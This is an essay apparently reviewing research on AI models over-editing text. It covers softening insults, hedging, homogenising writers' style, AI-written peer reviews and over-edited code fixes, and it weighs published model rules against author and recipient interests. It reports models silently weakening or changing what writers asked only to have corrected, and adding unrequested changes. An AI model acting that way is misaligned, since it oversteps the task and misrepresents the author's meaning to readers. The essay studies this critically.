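Safety training that teaches models to avoid offensive words is the explanation that best fits the paraphrase experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini softened taboo sentences the most. The refusals by some translation models also fit this explanation. But safety training can't explain why GPT-4o-mini also made harmless casual sentences more formal, or why a model would change "may cause" to "causes".

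The idea that models take "edit" to mean "produce the best text" would explain the widest range of changes, including formal wording, longer words, altered arguments and missing hedges. It also predicts that strict instructions should reduce over-correction, which they did in grammar tests. But in van Nuenen's experiment, a plain request to "rewrite" a story changed it as much as a request to "improve" it. This seems to count against the idea, because the neutral request should have produced smaller changes if models polished text only because the user had asked for something better.

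That rules out a simple version of the explanation, in which the word "improve" triggers the polishing. A model may well have learned to treat any request to rework a text as a request for better prose, and "rewrite" permits changes to every sentence. Van Nuenen says the comparison doesn't identify the source of the tendency. He also repeated the rewrites with more and less randomness in word choice, and the pattern of changes was almost identical, so random variation is an unlikely cause.

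On present evidence, the best explanation for over-editing in general is that models misunderstand the task. When the text contains slurs or swearing, they also edit to avoid offensive words. Approval during training probably helped teach models which kind of prose counts as better, but there is little evidence that they soften an insult to please the particular person who wrote it.

### An experiment that would separate them

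A suitable experiment would start with pairs of messages that people rate as equally severe, one with an offensive word and one without. "This report is crap" and "This report is worthless" might be such a pair. Each message would also contain a few spelling mistakes, so that the model has something legitimate to correct.

The researchers would then vary the circumstances one at a time. The writer could say they like the message as it is, or say nothing. The message could be an email to the person it criticises or an entry in a private diary. The request could be "edit this" or "correct only the spelling". The model could return the whole text or only a list of replacements, which wouldn't require repeating the offensive word. People who didn't know the circumstances would rate the severity of every result, and human editors would work on the same messages for comparison.

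If the model kept the insult more often when the writer liked the draft, it would be responding to the writer's approval. If it kept the insult in the diary but not in the email, the intended reader would be affecting the edit. If it removed "crap" but kept "worthless", that would point to safety training, especially if it kept "crap" when it only had to list its replacements. If the two requests gave very different results and the other conditions made little difference, that would suggest that models misunderstand what "edit" means. Testing the conditions in combination would show whether several causes add up.

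Repeating the test on successive versions of OLMo would show when in training the softening appears. The base model would need worked examples of editing, since it hasn't learned to follow requests. The researchers could also test reward models with a request to correct only the spelling. They would compare the scores for two edits of each message, one that follows the request and one that also softens the insult.

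A higher score for the softened edit would still not prove that the reward caused the softening. To show that, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the ordinary reward and one with a reward that penalises unrequested softening, and compare their edits. An easier way to check the link with sycophancy would be to suppress the activation directions for agreement and praise, using the method of Vennemeyer and colleagues. If the softening didn't change, it would probably come from some other process.

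## Do writers notice the changes, and what follows if they do not?

People who let a model write much of a text tend to notice that it no longer sounds like them, but many seem satisfied with it anyway. After they rework the text a little, they seem to stop noticing what remains of the model's style. There is much less evidence about whether they notice a changed position or a softened criticism, which matter more to the text's readers than style does.

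### An essay on money and happiness

Besides testing edits of student essays, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. Afterwards, everyone rated their essay and the experience of writing it.

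A small pilot had shown that people used the model in two very different ways, so the researchers split the 55 into light and heavy users. The 28 light users said the model had written less than 40 per cent of their essays, and the chat records supported this. Twelve people wouldn't let it write any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than the control group did (p < 0.001) and as somewhat less creative (p = 0.04). The creativity result could well be chance, because the study compared five ratings. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much of a struggle the writing had been. But with groups this small, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations, so heavy users could have been moderately less satisfied without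 the study showing it.

The share of essays that GPT-4o classified as neutral was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 control essays were neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51. The paper's introduction calls it a "70% change in the argumentative stance", which could be misread as saying that 70 per cent of essays switched sides. The rating scales covered voice but not views, so they can't show whether heavy users noticed that their essays took no side.

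### Who chose to rely on the model

The researchers randomly decided who could use the model, but participants decided how much to use it, so the main comparison is not randomised. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

The control group contains both kinds of people, those who would have relied on a model and those who wouldn't. Let $h$ be the share who would rely on it heavily. Among them, let $N_1$ be the rate of neutral essays with a model and $N_0$ the rate without one, and let $L_0$ be the rate for everyone else without one. Comparing heavy users with the control group gives

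$$N_1-\big[hN_0+(1-h)L_0\big]=(N_1-N_0)+(1-h)(N_0-L_0).$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the model, and the second comes from differences between the people that existed before they wrote anything. Here $h$ is about 0.49 (27 of 55), so about half of any such difference ends up in the result.

Suppose the model has no effect, and the would-be heavy users write neutral essays 50 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. About 35 per cent of the control group's essays would then be neutral, compared with 50 per cent of the heavy users', an apparent increase of 44 per cent. For selection alone to produce the full 68.9 per cent, the others would have to write neutral essays only about 10 per cent of the time. A gap that large between two groups of ordinary people seems unlikely, so I doubt that selection explains the whole result, but it could explain a good part of it.

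Comparing all 55 people who had access to a model with all 45 who didn't would keep the benefit of randomisation. It would measure the effect of having access, which is smaller than the effect of heavy use because half the people with access barely used the model. If light use had no effect on neutrality, dividing the difference between the two groups by 0.49 would give the effect on heavy users.

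### People who asked only for advice

Light users rated their essays much as the control group did. When the researchers plotted embeddings of the essays, those by light users fell in a similar region to the control group's. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that people can use a model for information or advice without losing their voice or meaning.

The light users' ratings are also some evidence that selection doesn't explain the result for voice. If heavy users were simply people who never feel that an essay sounds like them, the light users should have given higher ratings than the control group, which still includes such people. Their ratings weren't higher. But the comparison is rough with 28 people, and advice could have lowered the light users' ratings by about as much as the absence of those people raised them.

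Two of the printed essays show how much a model can contribute through "advice". One light user asked the model how money leads to happiness and got a list that included basic needs, less stress, new experiences and freedom. The user wrote the sentences but built the essay on those points, so many of its reasons came from the model.

Another light user pasted in a draft and asked how to make it clearer. The draft said that "laughing at a great joke with family requires no capital". The finished essay drops the joke and says, in a phrase the model suggested, that enjoying nature "can generate profound joy without any financial investment". The draft's claim that one "can clearly see" that money isn't a necessity became "money is not strictly necessary". The wording became more formal and the claim weaker, much as in the edited student essays, even though this essay belongs to the group that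 resembled the control group. The writer read the suggestions and chose to adopt them, so people can notice a change without minding it.

Writers may also notice a change of tone more readily than a change of content. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) compares people who wrote counterspeech (messages that challenge hateful ones) alone with people who had one of three kinds of AI help. All three kinds made the tone feel less authentic to the writers, but only unguided co-writing with the model also made them feel that the message reflected their thoughts less.

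### Making a model's draft sound like oneself

Some people try to remove a model's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. The final analysis covers 81 people. Each chose six kinds of text for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology, and wrote two alone. For the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

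The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to give similar numbers to texts by the same author. To check the model, they gave it one unaided text and 81 candidates, one by the same person. It ranked the right candidate first 45 per cent of the time, against about 1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore detects personal style, though far from perfectly.

Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style by 0.55 on a scale much like Cohen's d, and away from the model's style by 0.41. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own, by 1.43 on the same scale. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled the unaided writing of the person who edited them.

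The participants, however, rated their edited texts as being as much in their own style as the texts they had written alone. The difference was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.19, so any difference is probably small. They could recognize the model's style, because they rated the model's unedited drafts clearly lower. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the measurements (0.24).

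One participant changed an apology's "behavior" to "behaviour" and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The text's measured similarity to the participant's own writing rose, and an AI detector that had rated the draft as almost certainly AI-written no longer flagged it. Another participant made a few changes to wedding vows, such as replacing "quick wit" with "love", and the measured similarity to their own writing fell slightly.

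Baumler and colleagues think the participants may have missed what remained of the model's style, or noticed it and not thought it mattered. The measurement may also exaggerate the gap, because it compares each edited text with only two unaided ones, both written for different tasks, and a person's style can vary between, say, wedding vows and an apology. Still, 58 of the 81 said they would choose to edit a model's draft for this kind of writing in future, while 20 preferred to write alone.

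Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users noticed that their essays didn't sound like them. The most likely reason they differed from Baumler and colleagues' participants is that the participants had just spent time putting their own words into the text. A writer who asks a model to polish a draft starts instead with an original in their own voice, which they can compare with the rewrite. But if they make a few corrections to the rewrite without looking back at the original, the result may also feel like theirs because they have just put their own words into it.

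### Peer reviews written with a model

Peer reviews offer evidence of how people use AI when the text has consequences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes the reviews of submitted papers. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, sorted the 2026 reviews into five classes, from fully human, through light, medium and heavy AI editing or assistance, to fully AI-generated. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half.

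Abdulhai and colleagues chose about 9,000 papers that had each received one review the detector classified as fully human and one it classified as fully generated, so both groups of reviews assess the same papers. They report in the abstract that the generated reviews gave scores "a full point higher". In the results section, however, the averages are 4.43 for generated reviews and 4.13 for human ones on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of 0.3, or about 7 per cent. Reviewers could give only even numbers, so the difference is equivalent to one generated review in seven scoring a paper one step, or two points, higher.

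The reviews also differed in emphasis. GPT-4o picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table shows the published figures converted into shares of reviews.

| What the review mentions | Human reviews | Generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 12% | 4% |
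| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Generalisation to other cases, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |

Abdulhai and colleagues correctly report that models were 136 per cent more likely to mention reproducibility, but this was a rise from about 2 to 4 per cent of reviews. The drop in complaints about unclear writing is more important. A confusing paper takes a human reader more time and patience, but it may not affect a model this way at all. If generated reviews became normal, authors would have less reason to write clearly.

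### What the reviews can show about editing

These figures compare human reviews with supposedly generated ones and leave out the three classes in between. They would be weak evidence about edited reviews even if the detector were perfect, and it is doubtful that the detector reliably distinguishes generated text from edited text.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram's detector on reviews whose history they knew. It labelled none of the fully human reviews as AI-generated, and only 3.1 per cent of the human reviews that a model had carefully polished. But when a model expanded a person's main points into a full review about four times as long, the detector labelled 92.6 per cent of these reviews as AI-generated rather than mixed. Some of the 21 per cent may therefore contain a reviewer's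 own judgements in a model's words. The detector described in *Sem-Detect* (2026) classed only 5 per cent of a sample of ICLR 2026 reviews as generated and 61 per cent as refined by a model. Pangram's figures for the same sample were 24 and 32 per cent.

Saha and colleagues also found that models sometimes added new content when polishing a review if the reviewer attached the paper, set a word limit longer than the draft, or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. A reviewer who asked only for better English could then submit a criticism that the model had added. This shows the risk of editing more directly than the difference in scores does.

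The most useful comparison of scores comes from *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), which studied reviews from earlier years. The researchers estimated from word frequencies how much of each review came from a model, and counted a review as assisted if the estimate was above 15 per cent. Assisted reviews scored papers about 0.24 points higher than human reviews did, among ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025 that had both. The gap was 0.34 points if the paper itself seemed to be partly model-written. The researchers then had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers by itself. Its scores were 1.6 points above the human ones for human-written papers and 2.2 points above for partly model-written ones. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, so its scores barely distinguished good papers from bad.

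The 0.3-point difference in the 2026 reviews looks much closer to the result for assisted reviews than to that for GPT-4o alone. I suspect many people who submitted "fully generated" reviews still chose the score themselves. The comparison is loose because the models, the scoring scale and the detection method all changed between the studies. Newer models may also be harsher.

Emi instead argues that the higher scores show reviewers are outsourcing their judgement, because the average scores would be the same if they used AI only to rephrase their opinions. That doesn't follow, because reviewers who use a model may differ from those who don't. For example, they may know the subject less well and hesitate to give a low score.

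A reviewer also enters the score separately from the text. A model that softens the wording of a finished review leaves the score unchanged, so average scores would not show the softening. A better test would be to compare reviews with equally low scores and see whether the polished ones sound less severe. An author who received a 2 with a gentle explanation might not understand what was wrong with the paper.

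ICLR's rules on AI use were looser than Abdulhai and colleagues suggest. They treat the reviews as a strict test of professional care because, they say, ICLR forbade AI-generated reviews and reviewers had reputations to protect. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* says that reviewers had to disclose any use of a model and remained responsible for what they submitted. The organisers ran two detectors and alerted the senior reviewers when both classified a review as entirely generated, but they did not want to penalise reviewers for getting help with the writing if their judgements were sound.

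### How recipients judge the sender

Recipients sometimes suspect that a model was involved. Authors accused 58 of the ICLR 2026 reviews of being AI-generated, and Pangram's detector classed 86.2 per cent of those as fully generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). But authors probably complained about the most obvious cases, so this doesn't show how many others they missed.

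Recipients draw different conclusions depending on the message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine receiving a message from John, a friend with whom they were planning a neighbourhood event. Some people also saw a note that parts of it "were written with the help of AI", but the wording was otherwise identical. Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

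| John's message | Warmth without the note | Warmth with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The note made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised, but not when he boasted or blamed. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by saying that people treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like. In a smaller study, they asked how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write each message, on a scale from 1 to 9. If the answers are $w$ and $c$, the message's value as evidence of warmth is

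$$V=\frac{w}{w+c}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the message gives no indication either way. An apology scored 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it. Blame scored 0.39 without the note and 0.50 with it, but that change could be chance, as could the increases for boasts and blame in the table. With about 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

Help with wording an apology can therefore backfire if the recipient finds out. The effect on an angry complaint is harder to judge. The note may make the sender seem less cold, which some senders would welcome, but the recipient may take the complaint as weaker evidence of real anger. Khadpe and colleagues measured what people thought of John, not how seriously they took his complaint.

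Disclosing even a little AI help can make readers trust a writer less. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a reader rated an author less trustworthy and sincere after learning that AI had written 10 per cent of a persuasive text. Another reader thought people should use AI only to make their writing clearer, which suggests that some readers would object less to edited text than to generated text.

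These experiments keep the words the same and vary what readers know about the text, whereas silent softening changes the words without readers knowing. The closest evidence is the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which a model's involvement made the writers' political opinions seem more extreme to readers who did not suspect it. This shows that readers can attribute a model's changes to the writer, but the experiment concerned opinions, not the force of a complaint.

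A direct test would be simple. People would write a real complaint, say what they want the recipient to do and how urgent it is, and then have a model polish the text. One group of readers would receive the original, another the polished version, and a third the polished version with a note about AI. All of them would say what they think the writer wants and how soon they would act. If the writer had said the matter couldn't wait but readers of the polished version thought it could, the edit would have failed, even if the writer was satisfied with it.

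## Should a model keep an insult it is asked to edit?

When a writer asks an editor to tone down an insult, the editor should do it. People disagree about whether the editor should keep the insult when the writer asked only for correct spelling or smoother sentences.

### Author, recipient and editor

One reason to keep the insult is that the author's name is on the text, and the author bears the consequences if it is unfair. The author also knows things the model doesn't. A tenant who calls a landlord "negligent" may have sent six polite letters first. A model that changes the word to "inattentive" attributes to the tenant an opinion they don't hold and misinforms the landlord, who might have acted on the stronger word. Because a few models edit text for a huge number of people, even a slight preference for mildness could reduce how much anger reaches landlords, employers and governments.

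The recipient of an insult hasn't agreed to the edit and, having no part in the conversation, can't ask the model to stop. Human editors sometimes turn down work because of the harm it would do to someone, and few people would say that this wrongs the author. The most defensible rule based on concern for the recipient is that a model shouldn't make abuse worse, for instance by finding a crueller word or adapting one insult for twenty recipients. That concern doesn't oblige the model to soften anything.

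The difference between keeping an insult and sharpening it is slightly unclear. Take the invented sentence "Your a useless manager and everyone know's it." Correcting the two mistakes makes it slightly more hurtful, because the manager can no longer dismiss the writer as someone who can't spell. Adding "including your own boss" would be a new attack. An editor can reasonably correct the mistakes but refuse to add that phrase.

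Others think that the editor should raise any concerns and then do what the author decides. People write things in anger that they later regret, and an outsider may see the problem sooner. But if a model comments on every swear word, writers will learn to skip its comments, including one that might have saved someone's job. A model should therefore warn only when the likely damage is serious and the author may not have thought of it.

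### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the reorganisation of 29 October 2026, which arranged the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation, but care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These two values can conflict when a model is asked to edit an insulting email.

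In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI discusses almost the same case, writing that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model can mention this and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants, which fairly describes a model that softens an insult without telling the user.

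The new version tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model should try to cover the plausible meanings of an ambiguous request, and should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) illustrated misreading a request with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. A model that removes the anger from an email it was told to clean up makes a smaller mistake of the same kind.

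The draft can also show what the user wants. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged swearing by default, but context could override this without an explicit instruction, as in OpenAI's example of a user who asks for a realistic pirate. A swear word that the author has already typed seems at least as clear a signal. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since retired most of its detailed style rules and that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

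OpenAI has also distinguished between creating content and transforming what a user supplies. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 rules let models transform restricted material, such as sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors. An ordinary insult is neither kind of material, so the distinction only indirectly supports editing one. OpenAI's rules apply more clearly to threats. The root-level rules, which no user can override, now put more emphasis on not breaking the law, and the company's separate usage policies forbid threats, intimidation and harassment.

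Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on specific rules. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Users may ask Claude to swear or to give harsh feedback. Anthropic lists unrequested moralising and refusing to engage with fiction among the signs of too much caution. But it also wants Claude to care about people in a conversation who aren't giving it instructions.

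Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no special rule for editing insults, but two of its principles apply. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being told to, and for harm it causes directly rather than through someone else's free choice. By that standard, adding an insult is worse than correcting one that the author then decides to send. Claude should also be open about declining all or part of a task, and should not deliver "a lower-quality or watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise". Removing the accusation from a complaint and presenting the result as a corrected copy seems to break that rule.

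Both companies' published rules discourage silent softening, but their models have done it in experiments. KIberblick notes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec, though an overall score doesn't show how often a model breaks the rules when it edits an angry letter. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, describes significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour.

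### When the author agrees to softer words

Softening can be useful if the author chooses it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. They had 1,574 people in the United States chat online about gun regulation, each with a partner who held the opposing view. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. At intervals, before that person sent a message, the assistant offered rephrasings that restated the partner's view, acknowledged it or made the message more polite. The writer could send one, edit it or keep the original.

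Writers accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. The assistance improved the tone of the chats, led partners to rate them more highly, and made people more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views. It didn't measurably change anyone's position on gun regulation, so the improvement didn't depend on one side conceding.

The experiment supports offering softer wording but not imposing it, because the writer saw every suggestion and could reject it. The participants were also strangers with no dispute to settle, whereas a tenant with a broken boiler wants it fixed and may not care whether the landlord likes the letter. Restating or acknowledging the partner's view may also have helped as much as politeness did.

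Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026), in *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, built a similar system for programmers' forums. It highlights the offensive words in a comment, explains the offence and offers milder versions. The researchers chose to keep the comment's negative tone, because changing it might infringe users' right to disagree. In a small test, thirty people found the system easy to use and effective.

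One published example shows how hard it is to remove only the offence. A user asks why they have received a "phantom downvote" (an unexplained vote against a post) and puts a swear word before the phrase. The suggested replacements are "pointless", "useless" and "same". The swear word expressed anger at the vote, whereas calling it "pointless" is a claim about the vote, and "same" implies that it has happened before. Deleting the swear word would have left the question intact.

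### Detoxification and its cost

Researchers call the deliberate rewriting of offensive text into inoffensive text detoxification. Models learn it from pairs of sentences, one offensive and one neutral. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes an English collection of more than 10,000 such pairs and a 2024 competition that covered nine languages.

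Some developers rank these systems by multiplying three scores:

$$J=N\times S\times F.$$

A single sentence scores $N\times S\times F$, where $N$ is 1 if a program classes the result as non-toxic and 0 if it doesn't, $S$ is its similarity in meaning to the original, and $F$ is its fluency. An unchanged insult scores $0\times1\times1=0$, even though it keeps the author's meaning. A fluent but vague rewrite with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.7. An equally fluent but blunter rewrite with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9 if the program classes it as non-toxic, and 0 if it doesn't. This scoring suits a forum that wants clean comments, but a general editing model trained on it would get no reward for keeping an insult.

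The score also depends on what the program counts as offensive. The forum system classifies "Python sucks!!!", a complaint about a programming language, as explicitly offensive. It classifies "SO isn't a code writing service. You should do your homework yourself" as a milder offence, although a volunteer on the forum Stack Overflow ("SO") might consider that a fair answer.

These mistakes affect some writers more than others. An expression can be offensive in one community and harmless, or part of the local dialect, in another. Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them. Dan and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors can misclassify dialect words, reclaimed slurs and culturally specific idioms, and that detoxification may suppress legitimate expressions of dialect or identity. If developers use such detectors to filter training data, the model has fewer examples of that speech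 to learn from. A writer who wants one insult removed could get back a message that no longer sounds like their community.

Readers could also choose softening for themselves. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes a system that offers calmer versions of news texts and keeps the originals available. On 800 texts, the basic calmer version lowered a combined score for anger, fear and surprise by 13 per cent. The score did not fall for world news, because words such as "explosion" and "attack" were factual. Inoshita tested the system on simulated readers, so it is unknown whether real readers would want it. But the design suits insults well, since recipients who dislike harsh messages could read softened versions while the author's original stayed unchanged.

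### Five cases

Suppose a minister calls a reporter "a lying little rat", and the journalist asks a model to tidy a news article that quotes the remark. The quotation is a factual claim about what the minister said, so softening it would make the report false. Keeping the insult also serves the reporter's interests, since the public should know how a minister treats the press. A newspaper may replace some letters with dashes or describe the remark without quoting it, but readers can see that it has done so.

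A villain's insult in a novel characterises the villain and has no real recipient, so a model can keep it, or make it crueller if the novelist asks. Concern for the recipient is relevant only if the fiction is a pretext, for example if the villain's victim has the name and address of the author's neighbour.

In an angry complaint to a company, the author's anger shows how serious the failure was, so a model asked to check the spelling should keep "your repair service is a disgrace". But the person who opens the letter probably didn't cause the problem. If the draft calls the reader a moron, the model could point out that this person may decide how quickly the refund arrives. The author may still prefer to keep the line. People who put the author first would have the model keep it without comment, while those who worry about the recipient would want the model to at least give the warning.

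The positions differ most on a harsh email to a colleague. The author has to work with the recipient afterwards, and a manager's insult can do more harm than an equal's because the recipient can't safely answer it. "Your report is lazy, and you should be embarrassed to have sent it" is cruel, but it is also a judgement of work that the manager is responsible for assessing. If the manager asked for proofreading, a good response would leave the sentence alone and briefly note that "careless" instead of "lazy" would make the criticism about the work. If the manager asked for a more professional email, the model could make that change and say so. But an insult about the colleague's race or disability is not a judgement of their work, and a model has good reason to decline to polish it.

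"Pay me by Friday or I'll be waiting outside your daughter's school" is a threat to a private person, whatever its tone. Fixing its grammar could make it more credible, and both companies' rules give a model grounds to refuse. Softening it would make things worse, because "It would be a shame if something happened on Friday" is just as frightening to the recipient and easier for the sender to deny. Yet a model should copy or translate the original words exactly for a victim who wants to show them to the police. The model can't tell from the text alone whether to help, so it has to work out who is asking and why.

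### What each response leaves to the author

| Response | What the author learns | What the author can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Silent softening | Nothing, unless they compare the two texts | Very little, because they don't know there was a choice |
| Refusal | That the model objects, and perhaps why | Whether to reword the text, edit it by hand or give up |
| Faithful edit with a comment | What the insult might cost them | Whether to keep, change or delete it |
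| Two labelled versions | How a milder text would read | Which version to send, or which parts of each |

The one real argument for silently softening insults is that it may protect recipients more reliably than a warning does, because an angry author who would ignore a warning can't restore a word they don't know is missing. But softening also hides the author's hostility from its target. Someone whose colleague is bullying them may need to know about that hostility, and may later need the original messages as evidence.

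An open refusal is honest and suits a threat, but it is a poor response to most insults because the author loses the help they asked for. If a long letter contains one vile sentence, the model could correct everything else, leave that sentence unchanged and tell the author it has done so.

A faithful edit with a comment works best when the request was narrow, since the author gets what they asked for and can ignore the comment. Two versions are more useful when "polish this" could mean either better grammar or a kinder tone, but they take longer to read, and a tired author may send the smoother one. Writers in Argyle and colleagues' study accepted most of the suggestions they saw, so the label on the milder version matters. "Milder, and no longer says that the report was careless" is a better label than "More professional", which sounds like a recommendation, because it lets the author see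 what they would be giving up.

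## How can a writer keep a rewrite close to the original?

A writer can usually get a more faithful edit by telling the model what to leave alone. The clearest evidence comes from program code, and the results for prose are weaker.

### A test with a known smallest edit

A researcher who plants a bug in a working program knows which small change would repair it, so most other changes a model makes are unnecessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Half of the functions needed only a single token changed, and none needed changes to more than two lines. The researchers then used automatic tests to check whether each repaired function worked.

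One bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding checks and features that none of the tests required. Both fixes passed the tests, so you couldn't tell them apart from the test results alone.

Excess edit distance measures how much a model changed beyond the smallest correct repair. Let $C$ be the faulty function, $G$ the function after the smallest repair and $M$ the model's version. The distance $d$ between two versions is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is

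$$E=d(M,C)-d(G,C).$$

Suppose a function of 100 tokens contains one wrong token. The smallest repair has a distance of 0.01. A repair that also replaces 20 other tokens has a distance of 0.21, so its excess is 0.20. The averages include only repairs that passed the tests, so a model can't get a good score by changing nothing.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a request that ended "Fix and complete my function" cut the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, across 50 combinations of models and settings. The excess fell in all 50, and the share of working repairs rose from 81.5 to 83.7 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the excess fell from 0.30 to 0.16, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it fell from about 0.07 to 0.06. GPT-5.5 with the instruction still had about twice the excess of Opus without it, so choosing a model that makes fewer unnecessary changes can matter more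 than wording the request well.

Zhu and colleagues also tried several wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3 14B.

| Addition to the request | Excess edit distance | Working repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

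The differences in how many repairs worked are small enough to be chance, but the differences in unnecessary changes are large. A specific limit worked much better than a general request to preserve the original. The three-line limit had an advantage, though, because every bug in the test fitted within two lines. A writer rarely knows in advance how many mistakes a draft contains.

Giving models more time to reason before answering reduced the excess in some and increased it in others. Using a larger model didn't reliably help either. In one family of coding models, the excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.127 in the version with 32 billion.

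### Why prose may be different

The instruction "polish this" gives the model no definite problem to fix and no clear point at which to stop. When a model fixes a bug in code, tests show when it has succeeded, but no test fails when a rewrite changes "may" to "will".

Edit distance is also a better guide in code than in prose, where a one-letter edit can reverse the meaning. Three experienced programmers compared pairs of working repairs, and in 97 per cent of the decided cases most of them considered the repair with the smaller excess more faithful to the original. The measure isn't perfect even in code. A reviewer examined 100 repairs with a high excess and found that 17 were reasonable alternative fixes.

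The results for prose also suggest that instructions help only partly. Van Nuenen's request to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by 32 per cent, close to the reduction in code, although the two measures aren't comparable. Belem and colleagues tested instructions to preserve meaning and certainty, and these also helped only partly.

Models also over-edit code and prose in similar ways. Among the 530 most heavily over-edited code repairs from five models, 64 per cent added precautions that the task didn't require, and 63 per cent solved the problem again from scratch. When gpt-5-mini added a call for cautious testing to a student's essay against self-driving cars, the change was roughly like adding safety checks to a function with one wrong symbol. Zhu and colleagues think that models behave as if the user had asked for robust code. That fits the explanation that models treat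 "edit this" as a request for the best text they can produce, and it suggests that writers should say plainly what kind of edit they want.

### What to put in the request

**A writer can tell the model what kind of edit to make and set limits on it.** Researchers have tested such instructions on prose, mainly on sentences by learners of English. When Karpo and Chernodub banned rewriting, Claude Opus 4.6's precision rose from 58 to 70 per cent, but its recall fell from 51 to 31 per cent, which means it made about 40 per cent fewer valid corrections.

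A writer who is confident about spelling can accept that drawback. Someone writing in a second language may not want to, and could follow the strict edit by separately asking the model to list possible remaining errors without changing anything. Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

Eight sample corrections helped six of the seven models catch some of the errors they had missed. Adding a list of 25 types of error to the samples improved the results of only two models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One or two examples of an acceptable correction are therefore probably more useful than a long grammatical checklist. Copying a successful prompt from one model to another is also risky. With instructions refined for Gemini 3 Flash, the much smaller Qwen3 8B edited so little that it made only 7 per cent of the annotators' corrections.

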